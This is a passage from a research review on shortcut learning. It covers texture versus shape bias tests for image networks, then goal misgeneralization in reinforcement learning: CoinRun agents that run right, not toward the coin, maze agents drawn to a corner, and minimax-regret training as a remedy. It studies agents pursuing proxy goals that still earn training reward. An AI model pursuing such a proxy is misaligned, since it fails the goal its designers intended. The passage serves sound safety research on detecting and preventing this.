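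Adversarial training shows most clearly that the shape-bias score can be misleading. It more than tripled the shape bias on the original test, but the network recognised both shapes and textures less well than an ordinary one. This network has the highest original score in the table, so a designer who looked only at that score would choose it.

The network trained on both natural and stylized images could still recognise textures, with a sensitivity of 0.514, as expected, since natural textures remained informative in half of its training pictures. Kim and colleagues did not test the network trained only on stylized images, whose shape bias of 81% is the usual evidence that the remedy works.

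### What the new test shows about retrained networks

Kim and colleagues grouped 31 retrained versions of ResNet-50 by training method and compared each group's shape preference with that of the ordinary network. Each p-value below is the probability of a difference at least as large if the method had no effect, and researchers conventionally treat values under 0.05 as significant. The shape-focused augmentation group consists of the two networks trained partly on stylized images and one from Li and colleagues. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same photograph.

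| Training method | Effect the group expected | p, original images | p, new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape-focused augmentation | More shape preference | 0.181 | 0.018 |
| Contrastive learning | More shape preference | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| Adversarial training | None | 0.00005 | 0.489 |

All three results match the group's expectations on the new pictures, but none of them does on the original conflict images. There, only adversarial training significantly increased shape preference.

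Kim and colleagues take this agreement as a sign that the new test is more reliable, but the argument is partly circular. It assumes that shape-focused training makes networks use shape, which is what a designer wants to find out by testing. That group also had only three networks.

The result also depends on the choice of categories. When the group repeated the comparison with categories that lack a distinctive shape or texture, the effect of shape-focused augmentation was no longer significant (p = 0.919) and that of adversarial training became significant (p = 0.006). Kim and colleagues conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive categories, but the gain in shape preference could equally be limited to objects with a distinctive shape or texture.

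The results also don't show that the retrained networks use global shape, because the group's definition of shape includes local form. For instance, an iPod and a comic book are both rectangles, so a network has to tell them apart by details inside the outline. Even a BagNet limited to patches of 33 × 33 pixels had a shape sensitivity of 0.239, compared with 0.052 for one limited to 9 × 9 pixels. A network could therefore improve its score by learning more about small contours.

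### Measuring how much accuracy a network loses without a cue

REFINED-BIAS shows what a network can recognise from one cue alone, but not how much the network needs that cue in an ordinary photograph, where several are available. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* tests for this by weakening one cue at a time and measuring the share of its original accuracy that the network keeps. This matters because a conspicuous cue may determine the network's answer in a conflict test even if the network could recognise the object without it.

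To weaken texture, the experimenters used a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges. After smoothing, an ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy and people kept 98% of theirs. The network had kept 83% after coarse shuffling and 28% after fine shuffling. Removing colour made little difference to people or to the network, which kept 92% of its accuracy. The experimenters concluded that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture.

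The 80% figure comes from a favourable set of pictures, mostly photographs that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence, and the network only had to sort them into 16 broad categories. With all 1,000 ImageNet categories, the average share of accuracy kept was 62% after smoothing and 24% after fine shuffling. Smoothing still reduced accuracy less than shuffling did, but texture matters more when a network has to distinguish similar categories.

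Shuffling also adds straight lines where the pieces meet. As a control, the experimenters drew such lines over intact photographs. With an 8 × 8 grid, the lines alone reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 54% of its original value, while shuffling reduced it to 7%. The loss of structure clearly matters, but so do the lines, which a simple comparison of shuffling with smoothing does not account for.

A more basic problem is that the alterations may not be equally severe. By the experimenters' own measures, smoothing left about 52% of the fine surface variation, while fine shuffling left only about 18% of the edge structure. The network might have lost more accuracy after shuffling because shuffling did more damage.

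### Calibrating the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both kinds of damage on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of measurements of its patterns at several sizes, without using a neural network. They then calculated a number J that compares the differences between categories with the differences among pictures of the same category:

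J = scatter between categories / scatter within categories

damage index = 1 − J_altered / J_original

The group's Semantic Degradation Index is the fraction by which J falls when the photographs are altered. If J is 2.0 for the original photographs and 1.2 for blurred copies, the index is 1 − 1.2/2.0, or 0.4. The group blurred pictures to weaken texture and warped them with a flexible grid to weaken shape. They used many strengths of each and compared settings with similar index values.

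Jiang and colleagues tested five convolutional networks, including ResNet-50, and all five kept less accuracy after blurring than after bending at similar levels of damage. They conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of the earlier result. Matching the damage affected the comparison for at least one network. At one pair of settings where the damage was not matched, EfficientNet kept 75% of its accuracy after blurring and 73% after bending, so it seemed to depend slightly more on shape.

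However, the group changed the alterations as well as calibrating them. They replaced shuffling with bending, because shuffling creates artificial boundaries, and replaced the earlier experiment's edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. Either change could have helped reverse the result. They acknowledge that their conclusion depends on the alterations, networks, pictures and measurements they chose.

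Blur is a questionable way to isolate texture because it also softens contours, as Qiu and colleagues had pointed out. One of the group's own measures of shape, which compares changes of brightness across a picture, fell to 57% of its original value after blurring. Fine shuffling cuts up small contours and blurring softens them, and ordinary convolutional networks do badly in both cases, so the two suppression experiments may have found the same weakness.

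### Preference under conflict and dependence in ordinary use

A network can follow texture when cues conflict without depending on it much in ordinary use. For example, suppose the invented classifier of cats and elephants has only two cues, texture with an influence of 4.60 and shape with an influence of 2.20, and reads the shape correctly in 90% of the photographs. The table gives its accuracy before and after retraining reduces the influence of texture to zero.

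| Classifier | Texture matches the animal | Texture erased | Texture of the other animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| After retraining | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Before retraining, the classifier loses only a tenth of its accuracy when the designer erases texture, because it can still use shape. But it is always wrong when texture is misleading, because texture outweighs shape. A suppression test would therefore correctly suggest that the classifier hardly needs texture, even though it always follows texture in a conflict test.

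*Position* (Kayyam, 2026), a paper on the evidence for texture bias, compared conflict and suppression tests on the same simple, controlled images. Standard convolutional networks favored texture over global shape when the two conflicted, and apparent shape bias typically came from local fragments. Kayyam argues that the texture bias comes from the networks' architecture and that more data or augmentation will not fix it. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 22% to 81% without a change of architecture. The claim is more plausible for global shape, since networks trained on stylized images did little or no better than ordinary ones on the visual anagrams.

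A designer should judge a retraining fix by how much the network still depends on the exposed cue, because the aim is a network that stays accurate when that cue becomes unreliable. But the invented classifier shows that testing with the cue erased is not enough. The designer also needs to measure accuracy when the cue is misleading, on inputs that otherwise resemble those the network will receive in use. If the fix has worked, accuracy will still be high, and about the same whether the cue is right, missing or wrong. Conflict images can supply the misleading cases, provided the designer reports correct shape answers as a share of all the conflict images.

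There is little evidence of this kind for stylized training. The two suppression experiments did not include networks trained on stylized images. Kim and colleagues applied the measure from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* to their three networks with shape-focused augmentation. It indicated a significant shift towards texture (p = 0.025), but they regard this result as a failure of the measure.

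The shift could also reflect a real weakness. That measure weakens texture by smoothing the image, and the stylized-image network that Gavrikov and Keuper tested lost more accuracy under blur than an ordinary network did. A network may thus be better at ignoring misleading texture while depending more on fine detail.

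## Randomizing the goal's position in a few training levels

Stylization alters a photograph's fine detail as well as its texture, so it is hard to say exactly what a network trained on stylized images has learned to ignore. CoinRun is a cleaner case because the correlated cue is the coin's position, which a designer can randomize without changing how the coin looks.

In the original CoinRun game, the coin was always at the far right of the level. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) created the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how many levels an agent must train on before it can cope with new ones. An episode ends when the agent gets the coin, hits an obstacle or reaches 1,000 time steps. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones. But the coin was at the far right in the new levels too, so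 this test could not show whether an agent had simply learned to run right.

### Moving the coin in some of the levels

Langosco and colleagues trained several agents that differed only in how often the coin appeared at a random spot instead of the right-hand end. They counted capability failures on each agent's training levels, where the coin was usually at the end, and goal misgeneralization on levels where its position was always random.

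When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, agents ran past the coin much less often, and larger shares reduced the rate further. This rate and the death rate were measured on different levels, so they can't be added to give a total failure rate. Neither includes agents that died on the way to a randomly placed coin. The number of deaths on training levels shows whether an agent can still play the game, but not whether it can reach coins in awkward places.

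Even at two per cent, the agents had many levels with a randomly placed coin, about 2,000 of the 100,000 they trained on. Training lasted 200 million time steps, and Cobbe and colleagues put the length of a well-played level at 50 to 500 steps. At that pace, an agent would play between 400,000 and 4 million episodes, of which 8,000 to 80,000 would have a randomly placed coin.

The training method also gives these episodes extra influence. The agents learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains an actor and a critic on top of a shared image network. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come. PPO makes a move more likely if the outcome was better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it was worse.

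Suppose an agent has learned to run right, and its critic estimates 9 points whenever the agent gets close to the last wall. In an ordinary level, the agent collects the coin there and earns 10 points, 1 more than the estimate. If the coin is further back and the agent has missed it, it earns nothing, 9 less than the estimate. It may also jump against the wall until its 1,000 steps run out, so this episode can supply as many training steps as several ordinary ones. The rare levels therefore influence training far more than their 2% share suggests, much as the few misleading photographs accounted for most of the loss in the cats and elephants example.

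### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, because the coin may be on its route. Langosco and colleagues therefore calculated how often an agent that could not see the coin would hit it, and from this the rate of goal misgeneralization to expect from an agent that ignored the coin. Even the agent that had always trained with the coin at the end of the level ran past it less often than that, so seeing the coin apparently influenced its route somewhat.

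An agent can often get the coin without pursuing it. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent with the coin always at the end of the level, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin at random positions. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The group thought the 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

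An invisible coin is a better control than a simple program because the same agent plays with and without a visible coin, so differences in skill cannot explain the result. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used this control in *Goal Misgeneralization* when they repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm. Their agent, which had also trained with the coin at the end, earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. The weak attraction that Langosco and colleagues found may therefore depend on the details of training. Armstrong and colleagues' percentages cannot show whether it does, because they are not comparable with the earlier rates. The earlier paper used a different baseline, as one of its authors confirmed to Armstrong and colleagues.

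Armstrong and colleagues' remedy also needs levels with the coin away from the right-hand end, but it replaces the rewards in those levels with a single human choice. Their agent explored 50 such levels without receiving any reward, and a proprietary algorithm compared what the agent saw there with the rewarded situations from training. The algorithm produced two guesses about the goal, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin. A person could then pick the correct guess by choosing between two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, 16.2 percentage points more than the simple program.

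### A maze that needed more variation

Langosco and colleagues found the remedy less effective in a maze game where the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese can be anywhere in the original game, but when the group always put it in the top right-hand corner during training, the agent went to that corner in new mazes and ignored cheese placed elsewhere. They then trained other agents with the cheese at a random spot within a corner region, which ranged from one square to 16 × 16 squares. Agents trained with larger regions did better when the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The group found this somewhat surprising because the corner no longer perfectly predicted where the cheese was.

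Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied 15 of these agents, mainly the one trained with a 5 × 5 region. That region covers 4% of the largest mazes (25 of 625 squares). Only one direct route connects any two squares, so many mazes have a square where the agent must choose between the cheese and the corner. The researchers collected 5,239 such mazes, all with the cheese outside the 5 × 5 region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so it had evidently learned something about cheese, but it went elsewhere in the rest.

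Mini and colleagues could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would reach the cheese from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the distance along the route from the point of choice to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those last two points. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. Only the distance along the route affects how long the agent takes to get its reward, so the effect of the straight-line distance suggests that the agent responds to how close the cheese looks.

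The researchers repeated the analysis for agents trained with regions from 3 × 3 to 15 × 15. Every agent was less likely to succeed when the cheese was further from the corner, even the one trained with a 15 × 15 region, which covers 36% of the largest maze. Each of these estimates rests on about 550 mazes, and the researchers warn against reading much into the effect sizes. The analysis also records only whether an agent reached the cheese, so some failures may reflect a lack of skill in parts of the maze where the agent had never had to look for cheese, rather than a preference for the corner.

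### Why small variations were enough in CoinRun

Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within a stretch at the right-hand end of every CoinRun training level and varied the length of that stretch. An agent trained with coins in the last 20% of the level learned to get coins anywhere in the level. A goal therefore doesn't always have to appear almost everywhere in training, although the maze result might suggest that it does.

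| Experiment | Where the goal was in training | Training levels with the goal away from its usual place | Result with the goal anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues | Usually at the end, otherwise anywhere | 2% or more | Large improvement at 2% |
| CoinRun, Shah and colleagues | In the last 20% of every level | About two thirds | Agent gets the coin |
| Maze, Langosco and colleagues | In a corner region of every maze | Most, except with the smallest regions | Location still matters unless the region is large |

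The two-thirds figure is an estimate. Shah and colleagues chose positions in steps of 10% of the level's length, so the coin would have been 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along with equal probability, and two of those three positions are short of the end. Their 20% is how far the coin moved and Langosco and colleagues' 2% is how often it moved, so the two percentages can't be compared directly. The maze agents saw the goal away from its usual place far more often than the 2% agent did but still relied on location, so how often the correlation fails can't be the only factor.

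The amount of reward lost in each failure probably matters too. An agent that runs right and misses the coin gets no reward unless it turns back, so moving the coin even slightly can make the agent lose all 10 points. In the maze with a 5 × 5 region, an agent can head for the corner first and then look for the cheese, which only takes extra steps. PPO discounts rewards by a factor of 0.999 here for each step of delay, so a 10-step detour reduces the value of the cheese from 10 to 10 × 0.999¹⁰, or about 9.90. Training therefore does very little to discourage the rule "go to the corner, then to any cheese nearby", which resembles what Mini and colleagues observed. The dose formula for the photographs did not have to account for such differences, because every wrong label in that example was a full error.

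With a larger region, going to the corner first is a worse strategy because the cheese is often on a different branch of the maze, and the agent must then backtrack a long way. This would explain why the corner loses its influence only gradually as the region grows.

Another experiment by Shah and colleagues suggests that training levels can contain the information an agent needs without the agent learning to act on it. Their agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost a point whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which earned no points but destroyed a monster on contact. In 25-step episodes, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields nearly always made sense. When tested for 200 steps, agents trained on these short episodes kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, and collected fewer apples as a result. They had been rewarded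 for apples and never for shields, but had rarely been in a situation where collecting shields was a mistake. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had been in such situations, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step episodes.

Langosco and colleagues found a similar problem in a maze where an agent needs keys to open chests and only chests earn a reward. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it already held. They suggest that keys were easier to learn as a goal because the agent came across them more often than it earned a reward. A designer would have to vary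 the numbers of keys and chests to correct this, since moving them around would not make any key useless. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* directly varies the share of levels with surplus keys, in small grid mazes.

The agent's view may also help explain why CoinRun agents generalised so well from the last 20% of the level. The picture scrolls with the agent, so a coin looks much the same whether it is 30% or 80% of the way along. An agent that has learned to go to the coin when it appears can do so anywhere in the level. In the maze, the agent sees the whole layout at once, and the cheese's position in the picture shows how far it is from the corner, so the network can learn to respond to cheese in only one part of the picture. No experiment has separated this explanation from the effect of the extra steps a detour takes, and the studies also used different training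 algorithms and numbers of levels.

### What the coin's new positions leave unchanged

The conflict test and the remedy in CoinRun both move the coin. Success on the test shows that the agent no longer depends on the coin being at the end, but not how it recognises the coin. *Network Randomization* (2019) lists what varies in the original game: 34 backgrounds, 6 kinds of ground, 5 characters and 9 moving obstacles. The list does not include the coin's appearance. If the coin always looks the same, the agent could identify it by its colour, its shape or a few bright pixels, and random placement would reward all of these equally.

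Even with random placement, the coin is always to the agent's right, because the agent starts at the far left. A retrained agent could therefore keep running right and learn only to take any coin it meets. To test this, an experimenter could start the agent in the middle of a level with the coin to its left, or see whether it turns back after passing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues showed that their agent went back for a coin in a level where the standard agent stayed at the wall. None of the three CoinRun studies reports such a test, or one with a coin of another colour or shape, on agents trained with randomly placed coins.

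Langosco and colleagues did run such a test, using the maze with the yellow line. They placed the line at random in every training level, so its position never indicated the goal. Colour and shape were still perfectly correlated, and the agent's preference for colour showed only when it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It took the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting mazes where the way to the gem led through the line.

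*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) reports a flaw in this result. The software shrinks each picture from 512 × 512 to 64 × 64 pixels before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared completely about half the time and the gem only about 20% of the time, so in many runs the agent could not have gone to the red line by sight. The gem was also a slightly different shade of yellow from the original line.

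The researchers built a simpler version with 5 × 5 mazes, pure colours and objects that remained visible, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed. The seed determines a network's initial weights and, in this experiment, the levels it trains on. A trained agent reached a goal in about 4 steps on average, compared with 96 for one that moved at random. Most of the 100 still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still chose the gem.

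The explanation is that each pixel stores colour as separate red, green and blue values, and pure yellow is bright in red and green but has no blue. An agent can therefore find a yellow line by looking only for red or only for green. If it looks for red, a green line does not match its goal, so it goes to the yellow gem. If it looks for green, both objects match, and it may choose the line for its shape. Training does not favour either channel, and the agents' choice varied with the seed.

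Measurements only partly supported this account. On black backgrounds, the strength of an agent's preference for a green line over a red one explained 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. Another 100 agents learned to find a red line on a black background, where it was visible only in the red channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek expected these agents to agree with one another, but the agents split roughly evenly when they had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem. The researchers could not explain this. They also note that such simple mazes may not lead agents to learn general ideas of colour and shape.

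A conflict test between "colour" and "shape" can therefore be too coarse, because the network may be using one component of the colour. Because agents vary between seeds, a test on one trained agent is also weak evidence about the next. Among 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A designer who retrains an agent with random coins would have to repeat any test of its goal, since the new agent may have settled on a different feature. The remedy also requires designers to anticipate every relevant kind of variation before they use a system, which Shah and colleagues consider a core difficulty. In this maze, varying the line's colour would have been an obvious step and would have exposed part of the problem, but the agent's choice of colour channel would have been harder to foresee.

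### Looking inside the agents

Experimenters can also examine what an agent responds to. Langosco and colleagues did this with the CoinRun agent trained with the coin at the end of the level. They gave its critic, which estimates reward, 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. They also mapped which pixels most affected the estimate, and the last wall stood out at least as much as the coin. They acknowledge that the coin may have had some influence.

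In the test with the permeable wall, the agent always carried on to the right, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had associated reward with the wall. They learned different things although they share the same image network and PPO uses the critic's estimates to train the actor. Langosco and colleagues warn that an agent could pursue the wrong goal even if its critic had learned the right one. A check of a repaired agent would therefore have to cover both the actor and the critic.

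No one appears to have published these probes for agents trained with randomly placed coins. They would help distinguish between possible explanations of the agents' behaviour. If the critic had learned to value the coin, its estimate should rise when a coin comes into view, wherever the coin is. If the estimate also rose for a different object of the same colour, the agent would be relying on colour. With a permeable wall, an agent that pursues the coin should turn back after missing it, whereas one that runs right and collects coins on the way would keep going.

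The closest evidence comes from a partly repaired agent, the maze agent trained with a 5 × 5 region. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels, sets of values laid out like a map of the maze, in which activity was high where the cheese was. They replaced the values in these channels with ones recorded in another maze. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point of choice in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 values in the layer containing these channels could send the agent to the corresponding spot, though this worked less well for places far from the route to the corner.

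The network had thus learned to locate the cheese well beyond the region where it had found cheese in training, and this information affected its moves, but it still went to the corner in many mazes. The post *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* traces part of the failure to the same agent's last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction to move. These directions led to the cheese when it was inside the 5 × 5 region, but often led to the corner when it was outside.

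## How rare the randomized levels can be

Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in as few as 2% of CoinRun levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues tested shares as low as one level in 100,000. They also tested training methods that search for the levels where the agent's reward falls furthest below what it could have earned, and use those levels more often.

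### Why training can overlook rare levels

A proxy goal usually calls for the same behaviour as the true goal. If the true goal is to reach the cheese in a maze, a proxy might be to reach the corner where the cheese usually lies. A level is non-distinguishing if every agent that pursues the proxy perfectly also earns the highest possible true reward, as when the cheese is in the corner and the same shortest route leads to both. A level is distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly and still lose true reward, for example by staying in the corner while the cheese lies elsewhere. Training can discourage the proxy only through distinguishing levels.

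The group's first theorem depends on the share α of training levels that are distinguishing and on a tolerance ε. Training rarely finds the best possible agent, so they assume that it may end with any agent whose average return is within ε of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so

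average loss ≤ (1 − α) × 0 + α × 1 = α

If α is no larger than ε, the agent that pursues the proxy is within the tolerance, and training may stop there. Suppose α is 0.01, ε is 0.02, and the best possible agent averages 0.90 on the training levels. The agent that pursues the proxy averages at least 0.89, and any average of 0.88 or more is within the tolerance. If 95% of the levels after training are distinguishing, and the agent loses more than 0.5 on each of them by pursuing the proxy, it will lose more than 0.475 on average.

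The theorem shows only that failure is possible. Agents that pursue the cheese are also within the tolerance. Which kind of agent training produces depends on which cues the network tends to rely on, a factor the group deliberately left out of the theory.

Failure is still possible when α exceeds ε. The calculation assumes that the agent may lose everything in a distinguishing level. If following the proxy causes a loss of only 0.1 there, the average loss is 0.1 × α, which stays within a tolerance of 0.02 until α passes 20%. A habit that causes only short detours can therefore persist even when a large share of the levels are varied.

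### Choosing levels by regret

Regret is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets. The table gives invented examples for a mouse that goes to the corner and stays there. Cheese reached on step d gives a return of 0.999^(d−1), as in the group's mazes.

| Level | Best possible return | Return of the mouse | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner, 31 steps away | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
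| Cheese elsewhere, 21 steps away | 0.98 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In regret-based training, a program called the adversary selects the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on them. Here it would select the level with the cheese elsewhere. An adversary that selected for the lowest return could just as easily choose the level with the cheese walled off, where the agent has nothing to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in the corner maze, for most values of α about 80% of the adversary's stored levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the ordinary levels the generator produced. The agents did not learn to play even ordinary levels well.

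The goal of minimax regret training is an agent whose highest regret, over all the levels the adversary can choose, is as low as possible. In their second theorem, the group proved that if an agent comes within ε of this minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels.

The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole level. One agent could then in principle play every level perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. An agent within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level, and therefore also on average over any mix of levels. The share α does not appear in the result because the adversary is free to select only levels with the cheese elsewhere, however rare they are. If it did, the mouse in the table would have a regret of about 0.98.

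The guarantee covers the agent's reward but not its goal, so it can allow a mouse that habitually visits the corner before fetching the cheese. If the detour delays the mouse by 20 steps in the second level, its regret there is just under 0.02. The habit is then within a tolerance of 0.02, provided the mouse's regret is no higher in any other level.

The theorem also assumes an adversary that always finds the highest regret. If the adversary falls short by some amount, the guarantee weakens by the same amount.

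In many games the agent cannot see everything, so some regret is unavoidable. In CoinRun, for example, the picture scrolls and the coin may be out of view. Suppose missing information makes a regret of 0.3 unavoidable in some levels. If following a proxy also gives the agent a regret of 0.3 in other levels, an adversary that maximizes regret will not favor them. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) describe the general problem in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*. Once the agent reaches the regret bound on every level, the adversary samples only levels where regret cannot fall further, and learning stagnates.

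### Tests in three mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three maze games, each on a fully visible grid of 13 × 13 squares with walls on about a quarter of them. In the first, the cheese is normally in the top left-hand corner, but in distinguishing levels it can be anywhere. In the second, the cheese normally lies on a dish, but in distinguishing levels the two are apart, and reaching the dish alone ends the episode without a reward. The third is a version of the game with keys and chests. Its ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. Its distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that collects every key wastes time.

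The experiments compared ordinary randomization, which draws new levels with a fixed α, with two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores up to 4,096 levels, keeping those with the highest estimated regret. It sometimes trains the agent on stored levels and sometimes runs it on new ones, without training, to estimate its regret there. ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", does the same but also randomly edits the levels it has just used and stores the edited copies if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could move walls or the mouse's starting point but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

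Both methods have to estimate the best possible return. The group tried calculating it exactly, with a program that solved each maze, and also tried a practical estimate, the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level.

Training lasted 200 million steps, or 400 million with keys and chests. α ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The test used 256 distinguishing levels. The table gives the approximate shares at which the methods worked.

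| Maze | Ordinary randomization | Regret-based methods |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Needs about 10% | All work at 1%, some at lower shares |
| Cheese on a dish | Works from about 1% | Work at some shares where randomization fails |
| Keys and chests | Needs about 10% | ACCEL works at 0.001% with exact regret, but does worse than randomization with estimated regret |

ACCEL with exact regret worked in all three mazes at every share of randomized levels above zero. Level replay with estimated regret was the least robust combination overall. The agents that failed were still competent, since they did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in distinguishing ones. In the keys and chests maze, the group measured the proxy score indirectly, by how many keys the mouse was carrying.

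At the lowest share, 0.001%, ACCEL had few distinguishing levels. The agents trained in 256 mazes at a time, in rounds of 128 steps. If every round of new levels contained 256 different mazes, ACCEL drew about 1.6 million mazes from the generator during 200 million steps of training, and only about 16 of them were distinguishing. ACCEL could store altered copies of those levels, whereas level replay could only reuse the originals.

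Longer training also helped, but less. In the dish maze with α at 0.1%, ordinary randomization failed after 200 million steps and gradually stopped failing as training continued. This fits the first theorem if longer training reduces ε. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary randomization did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

### Why 2% is not a general threshold

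Ordinary randomization failed in the corner maze when 1% of levels were randomized, and it needed about 10% to work reliably. Designers therefore can't assume that the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun will be enough for other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2% as enough to prevent goal misgeneralization in CoinRun, although larger shares reduced it further.

By the same estimate as before, the maze agents met about 16,000 distinguishing levels at a share of 1%, while the CoinRun agents had only about 2,000 and replayed them, so a shortage of examples does not explain the difference. The chance of finding the goal by accident may matter more, though the experiments do not test this. Agents that run right often touch the coin by accident, which gives training something to reinforce, but a mouse that heads for the corner and stays there will seldom come across the cheese.

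The way the input presents the proxy affects the threshold. The mouse receives the maze as a stack of grids, each marking the positions of one kind of object. In the main experiments, six identical grids marked the dish and only one marked the cheese, which made the dish the easier cue to learn. With just one grid for the dish, even ordinary randomization was somewhat robust at small values of α. Adding more dish grids made it much more likely to fail, although the levels and rewards were the same. The extra grids had little effect on the regret-based methods, whose adversaries selected distinguishing levels about as often as before.

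A share of randomized levels that is enough to remove reliance on one proxy may not be enough for another, because the network may detect the second one more easily. Regret-based selection reduces this problem because it chooses levels by how much reward the agent loses, whatever cue caused the loss.

### Where regret-based training failed

The worst failure came from the practical estimate of regret. In mazes with ten keys and three chests, chests are scarce, so an agent is unlikely to achieve a high return by chance. The highest return so far then stays low, and the estimate understates how much better the agent could have done. With this estimate, the adversary selected distinguishing levels no more often than the generator produced them. ACCEL was affected even more than level replay, probably because its greater freedom to alter levels let it move further in the wrong direction.

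Exact regret solved the problem, but to calculate it the program had to compare 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that nobody can calculate regret exactly in complex environments, because this would require knowing the best possible policy. The results with exact regret therefore show what a better estimate could achieve, but designers cannot yet use exact regret in most tasks.

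*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that existing estimates of regret are still not good enough at identifying the most difficult levels, and that these levels become harder to find as environments grow. Its proposed estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, consistently improved the performance of several regret-based methods. The new estimate could help with levels like those with surplus keys, but better performance in difficult levels does not by itself show that an agent pursues the right goal.

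Other researchers have replaced regret with learnability, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses this approach. Learnability doesn't require calculating the best possible return, but it could miss a proxy. If the mouse always ignores cheese outside the corner, it never solves those levels, so they have no learnability even though their regret is high. The practical regret estimate has the same weakness when the mouse has never found the cheese in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that nobody had studied how learnability relates to goal misgeneralization.

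Successfully trained agents can also fail in some levels. For the corner maze, the group tested one agent from each configuration in 122 levels with the same walls and starting point but different cheese positions. Agents trained with the more advanced methods generally collected the cheese from more positions, but some agents still failed when it was on particular squares. A good average over random positions can hide such failures.

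Regret-based training also took nearly twice as long to run, 80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese mazes, because the adversary must try levels that the agent does not train on. The adversary also keeps changing which levels it chooses. According to *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026), this adds another source of instability to reinforcement learning, where the agent's experience already shifts as its behaviour changes.

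### What the level generator leaves out

Neither the adversary nor the designer has to know the proxy in advance, which is an advantage over moving the coin. If the generator occasionally varies ten properties of a level, the adversary can find whichever of them makes the agent lose reward.

A method that selects training levels can choose only from those that the generator or the editing program can produce. When the generator produced no distinguishing levels (α = 0) and the edits could not create them, every method failed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues then let ACCEL move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests when it edited a level. With these edits, ACCEL filled its store with distinguishing levels and could prevent the failure, even though the original generator still produced no such levels. The designer still had to decide which properties the edits could change.

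An agent can sometimes generalise beyond the variation it has seen. In another corner-maze experiment, the cheese was always within a region around the corner in the distinguishing levels, but could be anywhere in the test. Some regret-based methods still produced agents that found the cheese, whereas ordinary randomization did badly for every size of region. The second theorem does not guarantee such generalisation, because it covers only levels the adversary could have chosen.

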